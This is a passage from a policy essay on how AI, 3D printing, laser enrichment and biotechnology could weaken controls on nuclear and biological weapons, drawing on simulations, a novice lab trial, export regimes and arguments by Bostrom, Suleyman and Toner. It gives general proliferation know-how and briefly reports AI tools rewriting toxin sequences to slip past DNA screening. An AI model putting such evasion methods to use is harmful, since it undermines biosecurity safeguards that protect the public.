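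A dialogue is still far from a treaty. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt, and proposed starting with smaller steps, including hotlines and confidence-building measures. They also want countries with large AI industries to tell one another where their biggest data centres are. Intelligence services probably know most of the locations already, so disclosing them would reveal little. Each side could check the other's list against its own satellite images.

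## How progress in one technology weakens controls on another

A cap on AI chips becomes less effective as better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips. Progress in one field can also weaken controls in another. If governments restrict an input because a weapon needs it, another industry can develop a substitute for reasons unrelated to weapons.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs, besides the will, to build nuclear weapons. The list includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Existing controls rely on some of these being hard to get or hard to hide.

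| What the control relies on | Nuclear example | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A restricted input | Export licences for centrifuge parts | 3D-printed parts, or lasers sold for industry |
| Scarce skill | Few engineers can get a centrifuge plant running | Advice from AI models |
| A visible facility | Satellite images of large enrichment halls | A smaller plant that uses less electricity |

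A substitute matters most when it speeds up the slowest part of a programme. Suppose a state needs two years to design a bomb and then eight to produce the fissile material. AI that made the design work ten times faster would cut the total from 10 years to 8.2, while a technology that only doubled the speed of producing the material would cut it to 6. AI advice on warhead design is therefore less of a concern unless AI also helps produce the material. Allison and Herzog think it might, for example by advising on the layout of centrifuge plants.

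### A simulated race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog simulated how such substitutes could affect nuclear proliferation. They score the technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme as P(t), and those that help others find it as D(t). In 2025, P starts at 20 and D at 50, so their index, P minus D, starts at −30. A negative index means detection is ahead of concealment.

Evasion follows an S-curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off towards a ceiling of 120:

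P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years from the start and g is the growth rate. Allison and Herzog expect commerce to drive this growth. AI companies improve their models' mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning for paying customers, and the same skills could help a weapons programme. Detection rises in steps because governments have tended to upgrade it only after a crisis. It gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In their "moonshot" alternative, governments invest early and detection gains 12 points in year one, 10 in year three and 10 in year six.

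The index determines the chance that others discover a secret programme:

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

Detection is practically certain at −30, while its probability is 55 per cent at zero and about 10 per cent at +30. With the moonshot, the value of 0.4 becomes 0.6. States attempt a secret programme at a rate of 0.05 a year, or once every twenty years. In an "opportunistic" version, this rate becomes up to four times as high once evasion is far enough ahead to tempt states that had held back.

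The table gives the resulting probability of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Scenario | Initial doubling time of evasion technology | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, opportunistic states | Moonshot, opportunistic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

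With a constant rate of attempts, the results depend almost entirely on when evasion overtakes detection. Before that, nearly every attempt fails. Afterwards about 90 per cent succeed, so undetected programmes accumulate at about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year. With ordinary detection, the crossing comes after 6.3 years in the slowest scenario and 1.1 years in the fastest:

Limited AI: 0.045 × (10 − 6.3) ≈ 0.17 undetected programmes

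Transformative AI: 0.045 × (10 − 1.1) ≈ 0.40 undetected programmes

An expected number of 0.40 means a 1 − e^(−0.40) ≈ 33 per cent chance of at least one.

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection could contain the risk if evasion technology grows moderately. If it grows very fast, they would rely more on giving states less reason to want a bomb and on restricting the technology itself, for instance through export controls or limits on publishing model weights.

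They call the index a heuristic and say it is not meant to predict the future. That caution is needed because the starting values, 20 for evasion and 50 for detection, are assumptions based on a general view that detection is ahead today. If evasion started at 10 instead, it would not overtake ordinary detection within ten years in the slowest scenario, and the expected number of undetected programmes would fall from 0.17 to less than 0.01. In the fastest scenario, the change would make little difference.

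Other assumptions favour evasion in the long run. Evasion can reach 120, while detection can reach only 59, or 82 with the moonshot, so evasion is bound to overtake detection eventually. Even the moonshot's near-perfect result in the slowest scenario depends on the ten-year cutoff, because evasion would overtake detection about four months later.

The starting assumption that detection is practically certain, on the other hand, looks too optimistic, because inspectors did not find North Korea's enrichment plant before the country revealed it. The rate of attempts is also a guess. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in a given year. They check this against programmes discovered since 1991, but that count excludes any that were never found.

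The growth rates are the part of the simulation least grounded in evidence. The seven-month doubling time comes from measurements of some AI capabilities, and the 25-month one comes partly from the interval between two OpenAI models. Nobody has shown that a state's ability to hide centrifuges grows at the same pace as an AI model's ability to write software. The simulation shows which assumptions matter, but its percentages are not estimates of the danger, and evidence about particular technologies is a better guide to how large the danger is.

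### 3D-printed parts

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. It worries export control officials because customs officers can stop a crate of centrifuge rotors but not an emailed design. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Printed Proliferation* (2016) said the concern deserved serious consideration. *Internet of Nuclear Things* (Hoffman and Volpe, 2018) projected that the technology could challenge major controls on nuclear proliferation over the following decade.

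Most of that decade has passed, and the effect is still a projection. Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, reports no evidence that 3D printing has raised the risk of states or other groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. His source is a 2017 assessment, which would not include a successful secret programme, so the lack of evidence should not carry too much weight by itself.

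The practical obstacles he describes are more persuasive. Large components are difficult to print, the process is slow, and skilled people are needed to prepare the job and finish the part. Engineers also know less about how printed parts behave than about machined ones, a serious drawback for a rotor that spins at very high speed. Participants in a workshop held by the Stanley Center (2019), an American policy organisation, expected manufacturing with printers to still require skilled workers, but with less demand for some conventional machining skills and more for computer-aided design and the production of metal powders.

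A state that printed its centrifuges would also leave some of the old traces and a few new ones. A hall of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one of machined centrifuges. The state would also have to order special steel powders, some of which suppliers already control, unless it could make its own. Montgomery therefore suggests that intelligence agencies could watch for powder as they once watched for aluminium tubes.

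An order for a 3D printer or its powder would be weaker evidence of a weapons programme if the civilian nuclear industry also bought them. Engineers have been working on printed reactor components, including fuel rods and parts of pressure vessels, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019).

### Lasers instead of centrifuges

Laser enrichment is closer to changing the nuclear industry. In SILEX, the leading process, uranium gas flows past a laser tuned to affect uranium-235 slightly more than uranium-238, which makes the two easier to separate. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed Global Laser Enrichment to build a $1.76 billion plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The plant would initially process depleted uranium left over from an older enrichment plant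 next door.

Another country might use similar technology in a small secret plant. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant smaller than a basketball court could produce about 30 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. The plant would fit in an ordinary warehouse, and its low electricity use would make it harder to detect.

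Kemp's simple centrifuge plant, also meant to make enough material for one bomb a year, would fit in a school cafeteria. NTI instead compares this hypothetical laser plant with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres and which a state with that goal would not need. The comparison therefore overstates how new a small secret plant would be, though lasers might still save electricity and time.

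Laser enrichment's larger effect may be to change what a state has to buy. Centrifuge builders need materials such as maraging steel and carbon fibre, which suppliers watch closely. CSIS's *SILEX* warns that a laser plant would rely more on high-power lasers and precision optics, which have many civilian uses. Suppliers have had equipment made for laser enrichment on their export control lists since the 1990s, but a state could buy general-purpose components through front companies. The SILEX process would still need uranium hexafluoride gas, so inspectors would still have one familiar material to look for.

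People who learn the process in a legitimate plant may also take their knowledge elsewhere, as Khan did with centrifuges. A 2021 presentation published by the National Academies in Washington lists the transfer of people, knowledge and equipment to secret facilities among the risks of commercialisation.

Even a well-funded company has so far been slow to adopt laser enrichment. Global Laser Enrichment received its first licence, for a plant in North Carolina, in 2012. Low uranium prices stalled that project, and the company gave up the licence in January 2021, according to the NRC, the American regulator. It completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025 and aims to start production by the end of 2030, eighteen years after the first licence. That date is uncertain because the company has yet to make a final investment decision, according to Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment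 plant*.

A secret programme would not have to make a profit, so uranium prices would not have stopped it. But it would have to solve the same engineering problems without open access to suppliers. This process has been licensed and demonstrated, but no country is known to have made weapons material with it, and the secret warehouse plant is only an estimate on paper.

### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

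AI could weaken controls in biology by reducing the need for skilled people. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so the difficulty of laboratory work is a large part of what prevents a malicious novice from making a dangerous virus. AI models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge, but these tests do not measure whether the models can help a beginner do laboratory work.

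Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI models, or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy.

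The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

However, the trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have shown a statistically significant difference less than half the time. The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect, such as most novices succeeding with AI, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

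Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The gap was larger, and statistically significant, among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the data, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a small harmful effect, and an analysis chosen afterwards deserves less trust than the planned one.

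The models helped most with growing cells, where participants could follow step-by-step instructions. Their answers were often wrong when participants had to choose genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with AI found AI less useful as the weeks went by.

The trial measured only one of the barriers a biological attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They were also novices, so the result cannot be applied to trained scientists. The models date from mid-2025, so newer ones may help more, especially if they make fewer mistakes with sequences.

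AI companies have to decide how to release their models before such evidence arrives. The leading developers promise stronger safeguards for models that reach set thresholds of ability in chemistry, biology or hacking. In May 2025 Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both decisions were sensible given how little anyone knew, but neither shows that a model had crossed a threshold.

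### Slow organisations and fast software

Montgomery expects new technologies to have little net effect on nuclear proliferation. He divides their spread into four stages: a state gains access to a technology, learns to use it, fits it into its existing programme, and copes with other governments' responses. Something can go wrong at each stage. The state may lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. If its programme was designed around one way of enriching uranium, switching to another may be hard.

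In his view, the Khan network slowed proliferation because its customers struggled with a complicated design and their purchases exposed them. He cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while simpler home-grown machines took an average of two. That comparison supports him only for states that would otherwise have built the simpler machine, and Libya might never have tried to build one.

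Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from earlier imports because it is a general-purpose commercial product. States will already have people who use it at work, just as Ukraine already had the drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of its military drone operations. AI might also pass on some of the practical knowledge that a blueprint leaves out.

Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports both sides. Novices with AI got further through the procedures, as Allison and Herzog would expect, but AI did not increase the number who could finish the work, which supports Montgomery for the models of 2025. The trial could not test his point about organisations because everybody worked alone. If Hymans is right that interfering leaders ruined many nuclear projects, technical advice from AI will not help much where such leaders already ignore their advisers.

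Advances in hacking would weaken another barrier, secrecy. CSIS notes that SILEX's owner keeps its laser wavelengths, pulse timing and separator design secret. A hacker could steal such details without the job inside the industry that Khan needed, and AI that finds software flaws would make thefts easier. According to Montgomery's argument, the thief's gains would still be limited, because stolen drawings seldom explain why the designers chose one material or tolerance over another.

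No such limit protects AI models, because a stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original. Progress in hacking should therefore weaken controls on AI more than it weakens controls on enrichment. This prediction is based on how the controls work, not on measurements.

### Satellites and automated analysis

The same technologies can help inspectors. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, and thermal sensors can detect heat from reactors or enrichment plants. Analysts outside government have used satellite images to find new Chinese missile fields in the Gobi desert. According to Montgomery, heat led to the probable discovery of a secret North Korean enrichment site at Kangson. The body preparing to monitor the global ban on nuclear tests uses machine learning to help tell explosions from earthquakes. National agencies use software to search trade and shipping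 records for suspicious patterns.

Automated detection of secret programmes is less advanced. Montgomery reports mixed results from pilot studies, and notes that some attempts to find nuclear activities by applying machine learning to news articles missed known cases. Allison and Herzog add that governments disguise their sites, which makes them hard for software to find without human help.

The rarity of secret plants makes the task harder still. Suppose a program examines images of 100,000 industrial buildings, one of which hides an enrichment plant. It recognises a real plant 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent buildings:

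False alarms from images alone ≈ 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

Investigators could not visit a thousand factories. Now suppose a second program analyses purchases with the same accuracy, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's:

False alarms flagged by both ≈ 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10

Chance that both flag the real plant = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90 per cent

A list of ten buildings is manageable, so combining several kinds of data is more promising than improving one of them, although in practice their errors are usually related. A company that uses powerful lasers, for example, may buy suspicious equipment and also have a suspicious-looking building. If laser plants and printed parts make enrichment look more like ordinary industry, each detection program will also make more mistakes.

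States that want to hide sites can study the same satellite images to learn what gives a site away. They can also use AI to produce false images and documents. Which side gains more is unknown. Allison and Herzog's simulation does not settle the question because faster AI speeds up evasion across its three scenarios, while the detection steps stay fixed. Faster AI should improve some detection tools too.

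Slow institutions may be the main reason to expect detection to lag. Developers can release a new AI model as soon as they think it will sell, whereas an inspection agency has to test a tool, find money for it and persuade governments that it will not expose their secrets. Allison and Herzog warn that promising algorithms may sit unused for years. They propose that governments, inspectors and technology companies jointly fund new sensors, deploy them faster and set up teams to look for new routes to a bomb before a state finds them. Governments would have to pay for this without a scandal like Iraq's to prompt them.

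## Whether fixed limits can hold on several fronts at once

Finding more secret enrichment plants would not stop an engineered virus or the theft of an AI model. AI, biotechnology, cyber tools and advanced manufacturing are separate fronts, meaning fields in which destructive capability is spreading and which would each need their own controls. How the overall risk changes as fronts multiply depends on whether a failure on any one front could cause a catastrophe, or whether an attacker would have to get past several barriers in turn. The calculations below use invented numbers to show how much the two cases differ.

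### When any failure is enough

Suppose each front has its own control regime, and the collapse of any one leads to catastrophe. Suppose also that each regime has a 98 per cent chance of holding in a given year, and that failures are independent.

One regime holds for ten years: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82 per cent

Five regimes all hold for ten years: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

To bring the five regimes back to 82 per cent, governments would have to cut each one's yearly chance of failure from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Every new regime therefore raises the standard that the existing ones have to meet.

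Two per cent a year is close to the NPT's record. In the treaty's 56 years, one member, North Korea, has announced its withdrawal and tested a bomb, which works out at 1.8 per cent a year, though nobody can estimate a rate reliably from one event. The model fits North Korea's case poorly, because the cap failed but no catastrophe followed. A government that owns a bomb usually has strong reasons not to use it. The model fits better where a failure would give a weapon to people who want to use it at once, as might happen with an engineered virus.

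### When an attacker needs several successes

A group that wanted to start a pandemic would have to find skilled people, obtain genetic material and avoid discovery while it worked. Suppose each of these three barriers stops 80 per cent of attempts:

Attempts that get through: 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent

Three mediocre barriers together stop more than 99 per cent of attempts, and a fourth would let through only 0.16 per cent. Now suppose that a single advance, such as a much more capable AI model, cuts the share that each barrier stops to 40 per cent:

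Attempts that get through: 0.6³ = 21.6 per cent

Suppose three independent barriers each stop 80 per cent of attempts, and a technical advance halves that to 40 per cent. The share of attempts that succeed rises 27-fold, from 0.8 per cent to 21.6 per cent. If twenty groups each tried once, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 15 per cent to 99 per cent. If the advance had weakened only one barrier, 2.4 per cent of attempts would succeed.

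Defenders therefore need to know whether an advance weakens every barrier or just one. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is mildly reassuring because AI seemed to help novices with some steps more than others, but the trial tested only models from mid-2025.

### Failures with a common cause

Real regimes share member governments, budgets and technologies, so one event can damage several of them. The table compares five independent regimes with five that always fail together. Each regime still has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year.

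| Regimes that fail within ten years | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| At least one | 64% | 18% |
| At least three | 5% | 18% |
| All five | 0.02% | 18% |

Correlation between failures makes people safer if a single failure is enough for catastrophe, because the failures cluster and most decades pass without any. But it makes disaster about four times as likely if society could cope with one or two failures but not three.

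For an attacker facing several barriers, correlation helps the attacker. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody makes the advance that weakens all three barriers:

Attempts that get through on average: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 21.6 ≈ 2.9 per cent

If a planner knew only that each of the three barriers stops 76 per cent of attempts on average, and treated the barriers as independent, the planner would expect 0.24³ ≈ 1.4 per cent of attempts to get past all three. That is half the true figure, even though the average for each barrier is correct.

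A government that sees one regime collapse may stop investing in the others, making further failures more likely. The chance that five otherwise independent regimes all survive is still 36 per cent, because this effect begins only after a first failure.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, Western governments used a committee called COCOM to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Its 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, they also decided to work with Russia to improve Russian access to high-technology markets. Russia became a founding member of the successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement's 42 states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each government makes its own export decisions, but any member can block a change to the lists.

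Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used this veto to stop updates, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) lists quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits among the blocked items. Members can still agree on less contested goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that they revised entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment at their December 2025 meeting.

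Other members worked around the veto. France, Germany, the Netherlands and several others wrote national lists, which can differ in wording and coverage. In May 2025 the EU's member states committed to a common set of controls outside the Wassenaar consensus, and in September the European Commission added the items to the EU's list. The Commission extended these controls to more data-centre chips and chipmaking tools on 19 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). American and European officials have also discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it, which a CSIS analysis described by WorldECR (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one".

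The veto delayed the controls and made them uneven but did not prevent them. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes a similar pattern across the four main export control regimes in 2025. The war in Ukraine strained their work, but members still made small updates, and no one made a significant effort to dismantle the existing instruments. One great-power dispute has therefore damaged several regimes at once without destroying them, a result that falls between the two columns of the table above.

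To reduce the damage, governments that build new regimes should probably avoid giving the same few states a veto in all of them. Russia is not a member of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items, and the group recently tightened its rule on machines that make DNA. This is only one example, though, and the change might have been uncontroversial even if Russia were a member.

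A smaller group that excludes a rival, though, can control a technology only while its members make something that outsiders cannot. Members have that advantage in the most advanced chipmaking tools for now, but they did not have it in missiles, as North Korea's exports showed.

### Too few people and slow procedures

Governments also have a limited number of people to run these regimes. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. In March 2026 the United States gave the annual briefing on the resolution because the council had not yet appointed that year's committee chairs. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that the 1540 committee's group of experts also had vacancies, and that UN bodies were discussing how to share costs as funding tightened. The committee on Iran sanctions also lacks a chair, and the chemical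 weapons inspectorate is short of money.

Diplomats' time is also scarce. For November and December 2026, governments scheduled a conference on autonomous weapons, the last working week of the talks on the Biological Weapons Convention, and the annual Wassenaar meeting. A large foreign ministry can send a different team to each, but a small one may have a single diplomat for all three.

Inspectors are harder to share than diplomats, because someone trained to measure plutonium cannot judge a vaccine plant. This limits competition for nuclear inspectors, but each new technology needs its own specialists. Some of these specialists, such as people who understand the most capable AI models, are also in demand in AI safety, cyber defence and biosecurity, where companies can usually pay more than governments.

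Slow procedures matter most where the technology moves quickly. The EU added the blocked items to its list about three and a half years after the invasion of Ukraine. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, the computing needed for a given AI capability would have fallen about 47-fold over those three and a half years.

The EU's chip rules show the same lag. The 2025 list covered chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000, a score found by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip released in 2020, scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, so it fell below the threshold. The November 2026 list adds data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 and have at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. The A100 has about 6.0 by Nvidia's published figures, so the EU controls reached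 it six years after its release. American controls had covered it since 2022, which shows that one determined government can move faster than a group.

### Limits that serve several fronts

Broad rules could ease these strains by covering several fronts at once. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) already does this for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It forbids all states from supporting non-state actors that try to make, acquire, move or use these weapons or the means to deliver them. According to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, states must also adopt and enforce laws to keep these groups from getting the weapons. The council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution also binds states outside the NPT, and it has no withdrawal clause. A country can use the same export law and customs service for all three kinds of weapon.

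The United Nations said that by November 2025, 185 states had reported to the council's committee on their measures and eight had not. A state can report measures without enforcing them. According to UNODA, only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have national export control laws, more than two decades after the resolution required effective controls. The resolution also does not cover AI models or hacking tools as such.

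Catch-all controls, like the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted after the Khan affair, restrict exports according to the buyer's purpose. They can therefore cover a laser or 3D printer that nobody thought to list, and governments don't have to rewrite them for each invention. But they only work if somebody knows or suspects the purpose, which Khan's middlemen took care to hide.

A chokepoint can also protect several fronts. One limit on the computing power used to train AI models could hinder hackers, virus designers and centrifuge engineers. But it would not amount to three independent barriers, because if smugglers or better algorithms got around the limit, it would fail on every front at once.

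DNA synthesis screening is a narrower chokepoint that would still work if many other controls failed. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Someone building a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, however good an AI model's advice is. In 2018, Canadian scientists described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased fragments, so the danger of mail-order DNA is real.

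Many large DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 through an industry consortium, but others do not, and a laboratory with its own synthesis machine can make DNA without a supplier. The Australia Group's new rule covers exports of automated machines that build continuous chains of more than 500 bases, the units of genetic code, lowering the threshold from 1,500 (National Law Review). In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to screening rules for federally funded research, and President Trump ordered them revised in May 2025.

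AI can weaken this barrier too. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers patched it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore keep up, but only with continual updates, so it is not a fixed limit like 8 kg of plutonium.

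### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that targeted controls of this kind can protect civilisation in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

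Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could have tried to ban nuclear physics or confiscate glass, but scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered the method and pieces of glass would have remained everywhere. Export controls cannot restrict an input that is already in every house. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that fissile material is hard to make.

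His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups before they act, no global authority can reliably solve the most serious conflicts between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

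Nuclear restraint has worked largely because most governments decided that they did not want a bomb. Bostrom argues that changing people's motives would achieve little if individuals could cause mass destruction. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon. Catastrophe might take anywhere from one to 8,000 of them, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number then removes only a small part of the risk:

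Share of the risk removed = log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ 8,000 ≈ 0.30 ÷ 3.90 ≈ 8 per cent

Bostrom's estimate is 5 or 10 per cent. He concludes that a general defence would need much stronger global governance and policing that could intercept almost anyone who began to prepare an attack. In his extreme example, everybody wears a neck tag that continuously uploads video and sound.

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he has seen no data series showing that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that focusing on very unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy. The lack of such data is weak evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a sudden discovery would not show up in past data. It is a better argument against accepting worldwide surveillance now, before anyone has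 discovered a technology that would destroy civilization by default.

Surveillance on that scale would also create a new catastrophic risk, because whoever captured the system could use it to rule. In the first calculation above, it would count as another regime that must never fail. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves such drawbacks almost entirely aside. His paper makes a stronger case for more modest measures, such as developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. For example, he would discourage research on laser enrichment, which the United States has now licensed for commercial use. He would also have a few closely monitored companies supply DNA, so that fewer people owned synthesis machines.

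### Suleyman's partial exception

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues from history that useful technologies become cheaper and spread, and that attempts to hold them back have usually failed. He treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception, which he attributes to their cost and complexity, fear of their effects and decades of work to limit them. The exception is only partial because accidents, near misses and missing nuclear material show that even these weapons are not fully under control. He expects AI and synthetic biology to be much harder to contain because they are becoming cheaper and have far more uses.

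In Asterisk, Robichaud draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Jet engines, microwave ovens, radar and electronic computers all appeared in the 1940s alongside the bomb, and almost every invention of that era except the bomb has since spread around the world. He concludes that governments can choose not to build a weapon even when they are able to.

The main problem with Suleyman's rule is its choice of comparison. Microwave ovens spread because people wanted them and no government had much reason to stop them. Technologies that governments did try to limit are a fairer test. In Vaynman and Volpe's survey, 22 of 29 episodes produced some agreement. But many of those agreements capped the arsenals of states that already had the weapon, so they are not evidence that governments can usually stop a technology from spreading.

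A narrower version of Suleyman's argument holds. Governments can limit some technologies, but no treaty has yet stopped the spread of one that is cheap, easy to copy and useful to almost everyone. Several of the new technologies have at least two of these features. Even if governments had a 50 percent chance of limiting each of the four, the chance of limiting all of them would be one in sixteen, assuming the outcomes were independent.

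### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce forever. She separates controls on the most advanced models of the day from controls on a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies able to do it, but reproducing a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

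Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

She would treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer" for building defences. Her examples include helping power and water companies rework their cybersecurity, stockpiling protective equipment, screening DNA orders and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. She supports limited controls that lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the release of open models, and better forecasts so that the work can start earlier.

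Several buffers may run at once, and Toner admits that she does not like our chances if AI advances very quickly and brings several new threats together. Suppose a capability takes 24 months to spread and one team of specialists needs 18 months to prepare for it. The team can deal with one threat in time. If three appear together and the team handles them in turn, it finishes after 54 months, 30 months too late for the last one. Controls that added a year to the buffer would give it time for two. Three separate teams could deal with all three in time without any added delay to the spread, so hiring and training people early may be worth as much as slowing the spread.

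The buffer may also be about six months rather than 24 if the nearest follower publishes its models, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of how far that developer lags behind the leader. Six months is enough time for a city to buy protective masks, but probably not to replace the control systems in its waterworks.

It is also hard to tell when a buffer has started. Toner thought AI companies' own tests already gave a clear forecast that models would help novices create known pathogens. The trial by Hong and colleagues later found no significant gain in completing the core laboratory tasks. The forecast may still prove right for newer models, and an early warning does less harm than a late one. But if officials spend heavily on several early warnings, they will have less money for a threat that arrives sooner than expected.

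Toner's approach still seems better than a permanent ban for capabilities that get cheaper every year, because masks and secure software remain useful after controls fail. It works less well where defence is much harder than attack. No stockpile of protective equipment can protect a city from a nuclear explosion, so her argument is not a reason to relax controls on plutonium.

### Governing behaviour

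Vaynman and Volpe expect that states will be unable to verify limits on AI capabilities. In such cases, they propose that states instead agree on what they may do with the technology and watch for the effects of forbidden actions, so nobody would have to open military computers to inspectors. One such rule can also cover several technologies. A ban on attacking hospitals applies whether the attacker uses a drone, a computer virus or an ordinary bomb, and it does not become outdated when algorithms improve.

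The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably mattered at least as much as the protocol. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, when their opponents had little or no gas to retaliate with.

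Rules about behaviour may also be as hard to negotiate as limits on weapons. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. When a conference of 128 states opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia held up the agenda by objecting to the presence of observers, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

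The conference ended with instructions to develop, by consensus, a document that may contain no legal obligations. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, as well as Russia, opposed a binding treaty. Governments developing a weapon may resist rules on its use, as they resist a cap, because they expect to need it.

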